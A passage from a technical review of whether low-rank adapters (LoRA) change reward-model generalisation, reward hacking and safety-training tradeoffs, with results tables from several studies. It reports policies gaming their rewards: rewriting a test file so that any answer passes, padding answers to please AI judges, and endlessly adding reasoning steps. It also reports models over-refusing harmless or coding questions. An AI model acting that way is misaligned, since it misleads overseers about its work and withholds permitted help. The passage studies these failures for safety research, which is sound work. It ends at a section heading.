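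Yang and colleagues tested their Gemma reward models on two sets of comparisons unlike the training data. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human preferences between chatbot answers. The pairwise accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training comparisons | HHH, frozen | HHH, baseline | MT-Bench, frozen | MT-Bench, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 68.8 | 65.1 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
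| 40,000 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| 400,000 | 66.4 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 71.2 |

With 8,000 comparisons, the baseline was 3.9 points better than the frozen classifier on familiar data but 3.7 points worse on HHH-Alignment. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence of distorted features. However, the effect appeared on only one of the two test sets and was gone at 40,000 comparisons. It is also unclear how they trained the models in the smallest test. They list LoRA in their settings for Gemma, but describe their own method as fine-tuning all parameters when they discuss this test.

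If the baseline did use an adapter, capping its rank at 32 did not prevent the problem. We don't know whether full fine-tuning would have done worse, because Yang and colleagues did not train the same model both ways.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports results for both methods under distribution shift. WildJailbreak contains synthetic prompts, many of them disguised harmful requests or harmless requests that resemble them. ToxicChat contains prompts from real users, 7.3% of them toxic. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that look harmful and a smaller set of toxic ones. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for the first three tests and the share of prompts that the model flagged as unsafe for OR-Bench. The last row is for Ministral 3 8B, a general-purpose model about 20 times larger, which the researchers prompted for a verdict without training it.

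| Model | Training | Familiar prompts | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench harmless, flagged | OR-Bench toxic, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head | LoRA | 82.6 | 63.8 | 79.1 | 37.9 | 89.0 |
| Encoder, head | Full | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1 | 92.7 |
| Decoder, head | LoRA | 78.0 | 54.5 | 75.4 | 61.7 | 78.4 |
| Decoder, head | Full | 80.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 53.3 | 72.4 |
| Decoder, one word | LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 81.8 |
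| Decoder, one word | Full | 81.3 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 45.7 | 73.9 |
| Decoder, word and reason | LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1 | 88.4 |
| Decoder, word and reason | Full | 82.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 34.2 | 93.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | None | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6 | 94.7 |

In the three pairs trained on labels alone, full fine-tuning did better than LoRA on both WildJailbreak and ToxicChat. The largest difference was on the encoder, where full fine-tuning's lead grew from 2.1 points on familiar prompts to 5.8 points on WildJailbreak. That is much more than variation between seeds would produce.

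Full fine-tuning also flagged fewer of the harmless OR-Bench prompts in these three pairs. On the decoder, it caught fewer toxic prompts too, so part of the difference comes from flagging less overall. OR-Bench results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of nearly 20 points for the encoder with LoRA.

Changing the threshold for calling a prompt unsafe would not remove LoRA's deficit. For classifiers with a head, the researchers measured the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, which doesn't depend on the threshold. On WildJailbreak, this chance was about 0.71 for the encoder with LoRA and 0.77 with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also did better on ToxicChat and OR-Bench, and for the decoder with a head.

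These results under distribution shift all come from the original learning rates, at which LoRA performed well below its best on familiar prompts. The researchers did not repeat the tests at the tuned rates. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that high learning rates can make LoRA damage a model's earlier abilities, so tuning might reduce the gap under distribution shift, just as it removed the gap on familiar prompts. On the current evidence, adapters gave these classifiers no general protection against distribution shift.

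Writing the familiar test prompts in capital letters kept their meaning but changed the comparison again. Every trained model lost between 8 and 23 points. On the encoder, full fine-tuning's lead over LoRA grew from 2.1 to 6.3 points. On the decoder with a head, LoRA went from 2.8 points behind to 2.9 points ahead.

The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning mattered far less than the choice between a small trained classifier and a larger, untrained 8-billion-parameter model. Every trained classifier did at least as well as the larger model on familiar prompts but 8 to 23 points worse on WildJailbreak. The trained classifiers also flagged 27% to 66% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, while the larger model flagged under 3% and still caught 94.7% of the toxic ones. The larger model may have seen some of these prompts in pre-training. Even so, selecting a classifier by its accuracy on familiar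 prompts would have led to one that performed badly on the others, whether it was trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning.

### Training on text as well as labels

Yang et al. and the prompt-safety researchers both improved their models by training them to produce text as well as a score or label. The rank stayed the same in both cases, so the improvements help distinguish what an adapter can represent from what training finds.

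Yang and colleagues kept the part of the language model that predicts the next word and trained it alongside the scalar head, on the same internal states. The total loss is

(1 − α) × (preference loss) + α × (text loss)

Here α is a small weight, usually 0.01, unrelated to LoRA's scaling constant. In the version that worked best, the text loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the preferred response. Keeping the features useful for writing text is meant to stop them from drifting too far as they become useful for judging it. After training, scoring responses requires only the scalar head.

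Yang and colleagues derive the loss from an adversarial problem in which a reward model must fit the comparisons while a policy is optimized for high scores under a KL penalty. Under certain assumptions, this problem reduces to the ordinary preference loss plus two losses on the policy, one from Direct Preference Optimization and one for imitating preferred responses. They then replace the policy with the part of the reward model that predicts words, so the loss follows the original derivation less closely.

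With 400,000 comparisons, the added text loss raised Gemma's accuracy on familiar data from 72.1% to 73.2%. The gains were larger on HHH-Alignment, from 73.4% to 79.8%, and on MT-Bench, from 71.2% to 73.4%. With 8,000 comparisons, it raised the HHH-Alignment score from 65.1% to 71.9%, above the frozen classifier's 68.8%.

These models also had a larger, nonlinear head, which could explain some of the gain. Yang and colleagues tested a version with a linear head on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. With 400,000 training comparisons, the average score rose from 68.2% to 71.5% for Gemma and from 76.3% to 79.5% for Mistral. With 40,000, Mistral's score rose from 68.2% to 78.3%.

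The reward models with a linear head have the same form as the baseline, including the same adapter rank. Adapters of that rank could therefore represent a better reward model than the baseline, but training on preferences alone did not produce it. The rank limit does not explain the baseline's weak results on new data, though a researcher who saw only those results might have blamed it.

The size of the improvement also suggests that low rank alone does not preserve the features, since the text loss would otherwise have helped little. Yang and colleagues also replaced the preferred responses in that loss with ordinary pre-training text. With 400,000 comparisons this worked about as well, which is expected if the benefit comes from preserving the features. With 40,000 it raised the HHH-Alignment score only to 74.5%, compared with 78.7% for the preferred responses, so those responses probably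 also teach the model something about what people like.

The extra loss also helped without a rank limit, in the one run that trained every weight. A Llama 3 8B reward model trained with this loss scored 87.0% on RewardBench, while an existing reward model with the same starting point and training data scored 84.7%.

In the prompt-safety study, Ministral 3 8B wrote a one-sentence reason for each training label, and the decoder learned to write the label first and then the reason. Accuracy on familiar prompts rose by 4.0 points with LoRA, to 82.7%, and by 1.3 points with full fine-tuning, to 82.6%. This closed the gap between the two methods, which the researchers had expected to widen because they thought a longer output would be harder for a low-rank update. Since the reason comes after the label, it can't influence the label at test time and can only have helped by changing what the model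 learned.

To find out what in the reasons mattered, the researchers retrained the LoRA decoder with three substitutes:

- A fixed sentence about as long as an average reason gave 78.2%, no better than the label alone at 78.7%.
- Reasons written for other prompts, chosen regardless of their label, gave 80.3%.
- Reasons written for other prompts with the same label gave 81.1%.

Extra length alone therefore had no effect. Reasons from other prompts kept 42% to 60% of the gain, and the rest depended on reasons that fit the prompt. The model learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps, after which the sentence added almost nothing to the loss, while varied reasons kept adding to it throughout training. The researchers suggest that LoRA may depend more than full fine-tuning on this continuing signal, but they did not train the fully fine-tuned decoder on the substitutes.

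LoRA's 4.0-point gain is inflated by a poorly tuned baseline, and it shrinks to 2.3 points when the label-only decoder is trained at half the learning rate. The benefit was much larger on unfamiliar prompts. Training with reasons raised WildJailbreak accuracy by 13 points for LoRA and 11 points for full fine-tuning, and it cut the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that LoRA flagged from 66% to 29%. On these unfamiliar prompts, learning to write reasons made more difference than whether training could change all the models' weights.

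### From reward models to policies

Yang and colleagues also tested how their reward models held up under optimisation, using the same design as Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model labelled 20,000 comparisons, on which they trained proxy reward models from Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. They then had Gemma 2B write up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. For this method the KL divergence is at most

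log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 5 for n = 405. As n grew, the gold score for some of the ordinary proxies levelled off or fell beyond a divergence of 4, or roughly 150 responses, while the proxy score kept rising. With the text loss, the gold score kept rising as well. For the proxies based on Mistral, it reached about 1.5 with the text loss and 0.5 without it.

The weakness appeared sooner under reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues trained Gemma 2B against each proxy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They used no KL penalty, which makes over-optimisation more likely than in normal practice. With the ordinary proxies, gold scores began to fall early in training, and some of the policies ignored instructions or declined to answer harmless questions. With the text loss, gold scores rose along with proxy scores. GPT-4o compared the policies' answers to 100 prompts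 and judged those from the text-loss policies better in 68% of cases for the Gemma-based proxy and 73% for the Mistral-based one. It judged answers from the ordinary-proxy policies better in 27% and 21% of cases, and the rest were ties.

Yang and colleagues also swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate labelling mistakes. Over-optimisation got worse for most of the proxies. With the text loss, the gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards.

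According to their list of settings, all of these proxies used rank-32 adapters, so rank does not explain why some held up and others failed. The experiment also did not include fully fine-tuned proxies, which are needed to measure whether the adapter itself reduces or worsens reward hacking.

Sidahmed and colleagues tested the adapter on the policy separately. For each task they trained every policy against the same fixed reward model, and then had PaLM 2 L, a larger model, judge the responses. The figures for PaLM 2 S are the share of responses that the judge called harmless, the share it preferred to a baseline's (for helpfulness and summaries) and the share of phone actions it called correct:

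| Policy training | Harmless | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | Message summaries | Phone control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 77.7 |
| Full | 96.6 | 63.0 | 87.0 | 73.2 | 81.6 |
| Rank 16 | 96.4 | 61.3 | 86.5 | 75.5 | 86.4 |
| Rank 8 | 97.7 | 58.3 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 85.4 |
| Rank 4 | 96.7 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 73.9 | 84.5 |
| Rank 1 | 98.2 | 57.9 | 85.0 | 73.1 | 77.7 |

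Sidahmed and colleagues contradict themselves about rank. They report better policies at higher ranks in their text, but no significant variation in the caption to their results. The effect of rank differs by task. On phone control, rank 1 gained nothing from reinforcement learning and each higher rank did better. On helpfulness, rank 1 achieved about 60% of full fine-tuning's improvement and rank 16 almost 90%. On harmlessness and message summaries, rank 1 scored within a point or two of full fine-tuning.

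Adapters did worse than full fine-tuning on some tasks. On Reddit summaries, the judge preferred the small PaLM 2 XXS policy's responses 31.7% of the time when it was trained with rank-16 adapters and 48.4% of the time when it was fully fine-tuned, though Sidahmed and colleagues describe the shortfall on this model as marginal. On image questions, Gemini Pro gained 5.5 points from reinforcement learning with full fine-tuning and 2.5 to 3.9 points with adapters. These adapters again covered only the attention matrices, so their placement may explain some of the difference.

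The harmlessness scores offer limited reassurance about low ranks because the judge assessed only harmlessness, and a policy that refused every request would have scored 100%. Sidahmed and colleagues also reported final scores without tracking quality during training, so a policy that was still improving could have finished with the same score as one that had passed its peak.

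## Experiments on reward hacking

To detect reward hacking, researchers have to compare the reward a policy earns with a better measure of quality, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did with their proxy and gold reward models. When they picked the best of n responses by proxy score, the gold score followed d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score therefore peaks at a²/(4b).

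An adapter on the reward model could change the constants a and b. If it raised b by 20% and left a unchanged, the best gold score would be 17% lower, and the policy would reach it at a 17% smaller d.

An adapter on the policy does not correct the reward model's errors. It might only slow the policy's movement along the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, in which case a developer could get the same benefit by stopping training early. It would give more protection than early stopping only if the policy reached a higher gold score at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked much like early stopping, and the same could be true of an adapter.

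### Adapters on the reward model

The direct test would be to train reward models on the same gold-labelled comparisons, at several ranks and with full fine-tuning, then optimise the same policy against each and compare the gold scores. Yang and colleagues, whose text loss reduced over-optimisation, kept the rank at 32 throughout. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did not vary the rank either, but tested whether several adapters together are harder to exploit than one reward model.

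They start from a weakness in the KL penalty. In practice, the training algorithm estimates the penalty for a response y from

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

If the policy writes a poor response that has a probability of 0.001 under the policy and 0.002 under the reference model, the difference in log probability is −0.69, so the penalty becomes a small bonus. If the reward model also overrates the response, nothing in the objective discourages it.

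Zhai and colleagues therefore subtract a second penalty, β₂u, from the reward. They train five adapters on one frozen language model and use the average of the five scores as the reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty u. If the five scores for a response vary widely, the response probably differs from the training data, and the penalty lowers its reward.

This only works if the adapters disagree when they should. Ordinary LoRA ensembles, whose members differ only in their random starting values, turned out to be too alike. To drive the members apart, Zhai and colleagues stack the A matrices of all five adapters into one tall matrix and add a term to the training objective that favours a high value of

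(sum of the singular values) / (square root of the sum of their squares)

The numerator is the nuclear norm, a smooth substitute for rank. For example, suppose each adapter has rank 16 and equal singular values. If the five A matrices are identical, the stack still has rank 16 and the ratio is √16 = 4. If they read from completely separate directions, the stack has rank 80 and the ratio is √80, or about 8.9.

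The ensembles predicted preferences at least as well as a single fully fine-tuned reward model. With Llama 2 7B, pairwise accuracy was 68.5% for full fine-tuning, 71.0% for the ordinary LoRA ensemble and 72.0% for the diverse one. With a much smaller model, all three were between 69.4% and 69.7%. Averaging five models usually raises accuracy, so we can't infer from these figures how one adapter compares with full fine-tuning.

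The team then trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model both to label the training comparisons and to score the policies. The ordinary ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly up to a KL divergence of about 50, which made it hard to distinguish good responses from those of over-optimised policies at 50 to 100. The diverse ensemble's uncertainty rose more gradually, but policies trained on its average score still over-optimised significantly. Adding the uncertainty penalty stopped the gold score from falling in experiments with four random seeds.

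The full method also reached higher gold scores than ordinary reinforcement learning on both summaries and question answering. But the ordinary version used a single, fully fine-tuned reward model and no uncertainty penalty, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the adapters. The question-answering result is also weaker because its gold model had 3 billion parameters, fewer than the proxy's 7 billion, and had not labelled the proxy's training data.

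### Errors that reward models share

An ensemble can detect only the errors on which its members differ. Suppose each of five reward models has an error with a variance of 1, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/5

Averaging five scores with independent errors (ρ = 0) reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.2. With ρ = 0.8, averaging reduces it only to 0.84. The expected variance among the five scores, which an uncertainty penalty relies on, falls from 0.8 to 0.16 as ρ rises from 0 to 0.8. Correlated errors therefore make the average less accurate and the ensemble look more certain.

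In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles of reward models trained without LoRA reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members shared some errors and policies learned to exploit them. Ensembles generalised better when their members came from separate pre-training runs than when the members shared a pre-trained model and differed only in fine-tuning.

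Adapters trained on one frozen model share its pre-training, and each can change the model only by a limited amount and in a limited number of directions. They therefore probably share at least as many errors as fully fine-tuned models with the same starting point. Zhai and colleagues give the same reason for the poor uncertainty estimates of ordinary LoRA ensembles, but they did not test it by training an ensemble of fully fine-tuned models.

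Their diversity term may not fix this either, because it separates the directions the adapters read from, not the scores they produce. A language model can represent the same fact in many directions. If five of them encode response length, five adapters could each read a different one and all learn to reward length. The stacked matrix would have a high rank, but the adapters would still all give long answers higher scores.

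Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, tested LoRA ensembles as a baseline for their own method, AdvPO. AdvPO needs only one reward model. It measures how unusual a response is by comparing the model's final internal state e with the states from the training comparisons:

√(eᵀM⁻¹e)

Here M is a sum of eeᵀ over the training responses, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The value is high when e points in a direction that the training data rarely covered. AdvPO then trains the policy against the least favourable scoring head that is still consistent with the data. GPT-4 and human labellers compared the resulting policies' answers with those of other methods. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won, tied and lost:

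| Opponent | Dialogue: won / tied / lost | Summaries: won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO) | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| Ensemble of three separate 3B reward models | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| Ensemble of five rank-32 adapters | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19.0 | 84 / 0 / 16 |

AdvPO beat the LoRA ensemble by a larger margin than it beat ordinary PPO, which suggests that the LoRA ensemble made the policy worse than ordinary PPO did. This contradicts the gains Zhai and colleagues reported. Zhang and colleagues tried two versions of the ensemble, one with different random seeds and one that followed Zhai and colleagues' recipe, and reported the better result for each dataset. Both teams were comparing their own method with a baseline, which usually gets less tuning. A policy can also do badly without reward hacking if the uncertainty penalty is so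 strong that it discourages good responses.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a gold-reward test that supports the worry about shared errors, although it did not involve adapters. They trained three separate 3-billion-parameter reward models from one pre-trained model. On summaries, disagreement among the models did not rise steadily as the proxy score diverged from the gold score. Using an ensemble of five did not fix this.

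### Adapters on the policy

In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) were among the first to suggest that an adapter could replace the KL penalty. They trained LLaMA 7B with PPO to follow instructions, using rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices only, about 0.2% of the model's weights. They used an existing reward model unchanged, so the experiment tests adapters only on the policy. Several language models, prompted to imitate human annotators, compared the policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

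The policy won 37.0% of comparisons before reinforcement learning. After training with LoRA, it won 47.5% with the usual KL penalty and 48.2% without any penalty, averaged over three runs each. A public version of the model, trained with full fine-tuning and the penalty, won 46.7%. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA itself keeps the policy close to its starting point, because most of the weights don't change.

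Their KL divergence measurements show that the adapter did not keep the policy very close to the initial model. Divergence rose steadily throughout training with every form of penalty they tried, and after 180 steps it was about six times as high without a penalty as with the standard one. The win rate was best at a divergence of 0.05 to 0.12 per token and dropped significantly beyond that, but the learned reward kept rising in proportion to the square root of the divergence up to about 0.16. Over-optimisation therefore seems to have occurred between about 0.12 and 0.16, where the reward rose while judged quality fell, even though training was restricted to rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices.

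Better evidence for a protective effect comes from a measure that the reward did not target. Sun and colleagues had the models write short biographies and checked what share of the stated facts were correct. The share was 39.7% before reinforcement learning and 34.5% for the fully fine-tuned policy, but 39.4% for LoRA with a KL penalty and 38.4% for LoRA without one. The LoRA policy without a penalty wrote nearly as much as the fully fine-tuned one (218 tokens against 248), so answer length probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

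This comparison included only one fully fine-tuned policy, which another team had trained for less than half as long. Sun and colleagues lacked the computing power to run full fine-tuning without the KL penalty, and they acknowledge that their hypothesis needs this test. Without that test, we can't tell whether LoRA made the penalty unnecessary or the run was simply too short to need it.

### A bound on KL divergence that depends on rank

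Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, ran that comparison on a small scale and also tried to explain it mathematically. They derive an upper limit on how far training can move a policy:

KL ≤ μe^μ, where μ = √(rk) × (‖B₀‖‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖‖ΔB‖)

Here r is the rank and k is the number of inputs. A₀ and B₀ are the adapter's initial matrices, ΔA and ΔB are the changes in them, and ‖·‖ is a matrix's largest singular value. With everything else fixed, a lower rank gives a smaller μ and a tighter limit.

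The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model has one layer and sorts inputs into binary classes. It learns from labelled examples, not rewards. In a language model, later layers can amplify a small change in an early one.
- Training uses plain gradient descent with a fixed step size. In practice, language models use optimisers that adapt the step for each weight.
- A and B both start at random values. In standard LoRA, B starts at zero, so the term with ‖B₀‖ would vanish.
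- The entries of each input are independent of each other. The entries of a language model's internal states are not.
- The gradients never exceed a fixed size.
- The policy stays close to where it started, so that a linear approximation holds.

Rottman and colleagues discuss most of these limits and present the bound as intuition rather than as a prediction for real models. The last assumption matters most for reward hacking, because over-optimisation happens after a policy has moved far from its starting point, where the bound is no longer useful.

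The dependence on rank is also weaker than it looks, because the factor √r, which the paper identifies as the mechanism, comes from a loose step in the proof. The proof bounds the length of Mv, where M is a matrix of rank r, by √r × ‖M‖ × (length of v). But ‖M‖ × (length of v) is already an upper bound for any matrix, so the √r is unnecessary.

In a second version of the bound, the paper replaces the unknown matrix sizes with estimates and omits the factor √(rk), apparently by mistake. For a matrix with d rows and k columns, rank then enters only through

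(2√r + √d + √k)²

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this upper limit on the divergence grows by only 30% between rank 4 and rank 128, and the true divergence could be the same at every rank.

Rottman and colleagues trained three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K for 300 steps, with adapters of rank 4 to 128 on all linear layers. The KL divergence rose with rank in all three models and was about ten times as high at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below. Removing the KL penalty made little difference to accuracy. Averaged over ranks, GSM8K scores changed by −0.04, +0.20 and +1.49 points.

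Step size might explain this better than the bound does. The paper writes the update as BA, without the usual division by r, and reports a single learning rate for all the runs. That division makes early training look the same at every rank. Without it, the first change in the outputs grows in proportion to r, and KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the outputs. If the code also left out the division, a rank-128 policy would start out moving much faster than a rank-4 policy, regardless of what each can represent. Sun and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to scale when they reduced α from 64 to 1 at the same rank, which lowered the win rate by about 6 points.

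Low divergence may also mean that a policy has learned less. Without the KL penalty, the Gemma model's accuracy on GSM8K rose with every increase in rank, from 48.2% at rank 4 to 52.3% at rank 128. Each setting used one random seed, so this pattern could be partly chance, but we would expect it if the low-rank policies had learned less.

Rottman and colleagues also compared rank-16 adapters with full fine-tuning on the Gemma model. The divergence was about ten times lower with LoRA, with or without the penalty. Without the penalty, the final reward was just under 4.0 for LoRA and zero for full fine-tuning. With the penalty, full fine-tuning scored 3.0. They conclude that the low-rank constraint prevented a collapse.

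This collapse looks more like unstable training than reward hacking. The reward fell to zero, whereas a policy that hacks its reward gets a high one. The paper mentions no separate learning rate for full fine-tuning, and a rate that suits LoRA is often about ten times too high for full fine-tuning. The reward also came from checking answers and their format, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. The experiment is evidence that LoRA can make short training runs more stable, but it did not test whether LoRA limits reward hacking.

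### Shorter answers

*Judging the Judges*, the study in which three different rewards all produced a score of 0.295 with LoRA, comes closer to testing this. AI judges often favour long answers, and policies trained on their scores learn to write at greater length. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with no KL penalty. The results when GPT-4o-mini was the judge were:

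| Training | Score | Average length (characters) | Answers of at least 4,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.266 | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Full | 0.296 | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| Full, with a length penalty | 0.314 | 1,815 | 0.2% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.295 | 1,629 | 1.4% |

(The paper's text gives lower average lengths, 2,930 for full fine-tuning and 1,058 for LoRA, but the pattern is the same.)

The LoRA policy got the same score as the fully fine-tuned one with answers less than half as long. This looks like protection against reward hacking, since the policy improved as much while exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers much less.

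However, both methods used a learning rate of 0.000005 for 100 steps, and LoRA usually needs a higher rate. The LoRA policy's reward did rise more slowly during training. In every run the researchers plotted, answers got shorter at first, and with full fine-tuning they usually became much longer later. The LoRA policy's answers did not become much longer within the 100 steps, but it may have been at an earlier stage of the same process. Longer training or a higher learning rate would show whether its answers eventually did too.

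The scores are also an imperfect measure of quality. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini both to train the policies and to grade them, so a policy that learned to produce answers GPT-4o-mini rates highly would score well even if the answers were not better. When they regraded fully fine-tuned policies with a model from another company, the score of the one trained with GPT-4o-mini fell from 33.9% to 30.8%. They did not regrade the LoRA policies. The evaluation in the table also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of policies that wrote long answers.

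Full fine-tuning with a length penalty kept answers nearly as short as LoRA did and scored higher. If researchers know which exploit to expect, correcting the reward is more effective than relying on low rank to prevent it.

### Why limited drift is not resistance

A low KL divergence doesn't rule out reward hacking. Suppose the reference model already uses some exploit in a share p of its responses, and training makes the policy use it every time but changes nothing else. The KL divergence is then

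log(1/p)

This divergence is 3.0 for an exploit that appears in one response in 20, and 4.6 for one that appears in one in 100. Over a 300-token response, a divergence of 3.0 is only 0.01 per token, well below the range in which Sun and colleagues saw the best win rates. A policy can therefore hack its reward completely while staying closer to the reference model than a policy that has improved at the intended task.

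A simple exploit may also need very little rank. Suppose a policy earns more reward for longer responses, and its internal states all have a similar component c in some direction v. A rank-1 update can map v to a direction u that makes the response less likely to end. The update adds about cu to every state, so it acts as a constant bias against stopping. Improving quality would usually require different changes for different prompts. If so, a tight cap on rank could block the improvement and leave the exploit available.

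In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a student project for a 2026 Stanford course on reinforcement learning, Gernitis trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with three kinds of reward: one for a correct final answer, one for each reasoning step, and one for each token, based on how likely a larger model was to write it. Gernitis tested each reward with adapters of rank 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 and with full fine-tuning, using three random seeds for each combination (54 runs). Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning with every reward, within the noise of a 100-problem test.

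The policies hacked the reward for reasoning steps at every adapter rank, including rank 1, and under full fine-tuning, even though all the runs had a KL penalty. A separate model scored how plausible each reasoning step looked, without access to the correct answer. The training algorithm added up the scores of all the remaining steps, so a policy could gain by writing more of them. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to a peak of 46–51% after 20 to 40 training steps, then fell to about zero by training steps 60 to 80. By then, the policies filled the whole 1,536-token limit with reasoning and never gave an answer.

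Gernitis concludes that the structure of the reward, not the rank, determined whether policies hacked it. The per-token reward was the densest of the three but did not cause a collapse, because the algorithm did not sum it over the rest of the response and the larger model's long answers did end with a solution. Unstable training was probably part of the collapse, since the summed rewards made some updates about nine times as large as usual well before the responses reached their maximum length. The program also counted every new line as a step, which made the exploit unusually easy. Rank 1 was enough for this exploit, but subtler ones might need a higher rank.

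The *Countdown-Code* testbed (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking exactly but can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of model size. A model has to write a line of code that combines given numbers into a target number, and it has access to the file containing the test that checks its answer. The reward depends on whether the test passes, so the model can earn it by solving the problem, changing the numbers in the problem, or rewriting the test to accept anything. A separate check, which training never uses, determines whether the answer is correct.

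Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which were cheats. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two of the larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, learned to cheat in 80% to 90% of cases, while models of 3 to 4 billion parameters cheated in fewer than 20%. They attribute such differences to a mixture of size, architecture and pre-training. But they trained all the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with rank-128 LoRA and all the smaller ones with full fine-tuning, so the gap could come from the training method, model size or both.

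The results do show that rank-128 adapters don't prevent reward hacking. The final version of Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96.3% of cases, almost always by replacing the test with a line that accepted any answer. Full fine-tuning doesn't prevent it either. The fully fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B cheated about 80% of the time when 10% or 20% of a smaller set of 2,000 training examples involved cheating. One fully fine-tuned model and one LoRA model learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, without any cheating examples.

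*Countdown-Code* could provide the missing comparison because its true reward is exact and takes little compute. Researchers would need to train one of the 3-billion-parameter models with full fine-tuning and with adapters of several ranks, tune the learning rate for each, and compare how often the policies cheat once they earn the same reward.

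## Experiments on safety training with adapters

Full fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but it often makes the model less capable. In reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, researchers call this loss the safety tax. A low-rank adapter might avoid it by changing the model less.

### Refusal training on reasoning models

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) tested this idea on Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. DeepSeek had trained all three to imitate its reasoning model R1. The safety training used DirectRefusal, a dataset in which each harmful request is followed by a one-sentence thought that the model should not answer it, and then a refusal. Full fine-tuning made five passes through the data, while LoRA made ten, with rank-1 adapters on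 the feed-forward layers only.

After each pass, the researchers gave the model harmful requests from two collections, StrongREJECT (310 requests) and BeaverTails (14 categories of harm). Another model, Llama Guard 3, classified the responses as safe or unsafe. The researchers measured reasoning with AIME 2024, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP.

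Full fine-tuning made all three models much safer but worse at reasoning. Rank-1 LoRA made them about as safe on both collections and kept their reasoning close to its original level. The 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on programming and the Llama model scored slightly lower on AIME, while the smallest model's reasoning scores rose.

Some of the apparent loss of reasoning under full fine-tuning was probably over-refusal. The usual programming tests start the model's response with a line that introduces a solution. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this line because it led the fully fine-tuned models to write code when they would otherwise often have refused. A model that refuses a programming question scores zero on it, even if it could still solve the problem.

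The learning rate may also have favoured LoRA. Every run used a rate of 0.00005, but the best rate for full fine-tuning is usually about a tenth of LoRA's. The shared rate may therefore have been too high for full fine-tuning and increased its forgetting.

Better training data can remove most of the safety tax without any limit on rank. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned another 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on DirectRefusal, at the same learning rate. Safe responses rose from 38.3% to 99.5%, but average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. They then had the model rewrite the thoughts and refusals in its own words, and trained the original model on the rewritten versions. This model gave safe responses 96.3% of the time, and its reasoning accuracy was 48.7%, a recovery of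 30 of the 39 points lost. Xie and colleagues conclude that the damage comes mainly from imitating text unlike the model's own.

Full fine-tuning may do better than LoRA on data of this kind. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, reproduced ThinkSafe, a method that trains a model on refusals it wrote itself. With full fine-tuning, they got stronger results than those originally published for ThinkSafe with LoRA. Other differences in set-up could have contributed, but LoRA's advantage on DirectRefusal can't be assumed to hold on other datasets.

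### Why rank 1 can be enough

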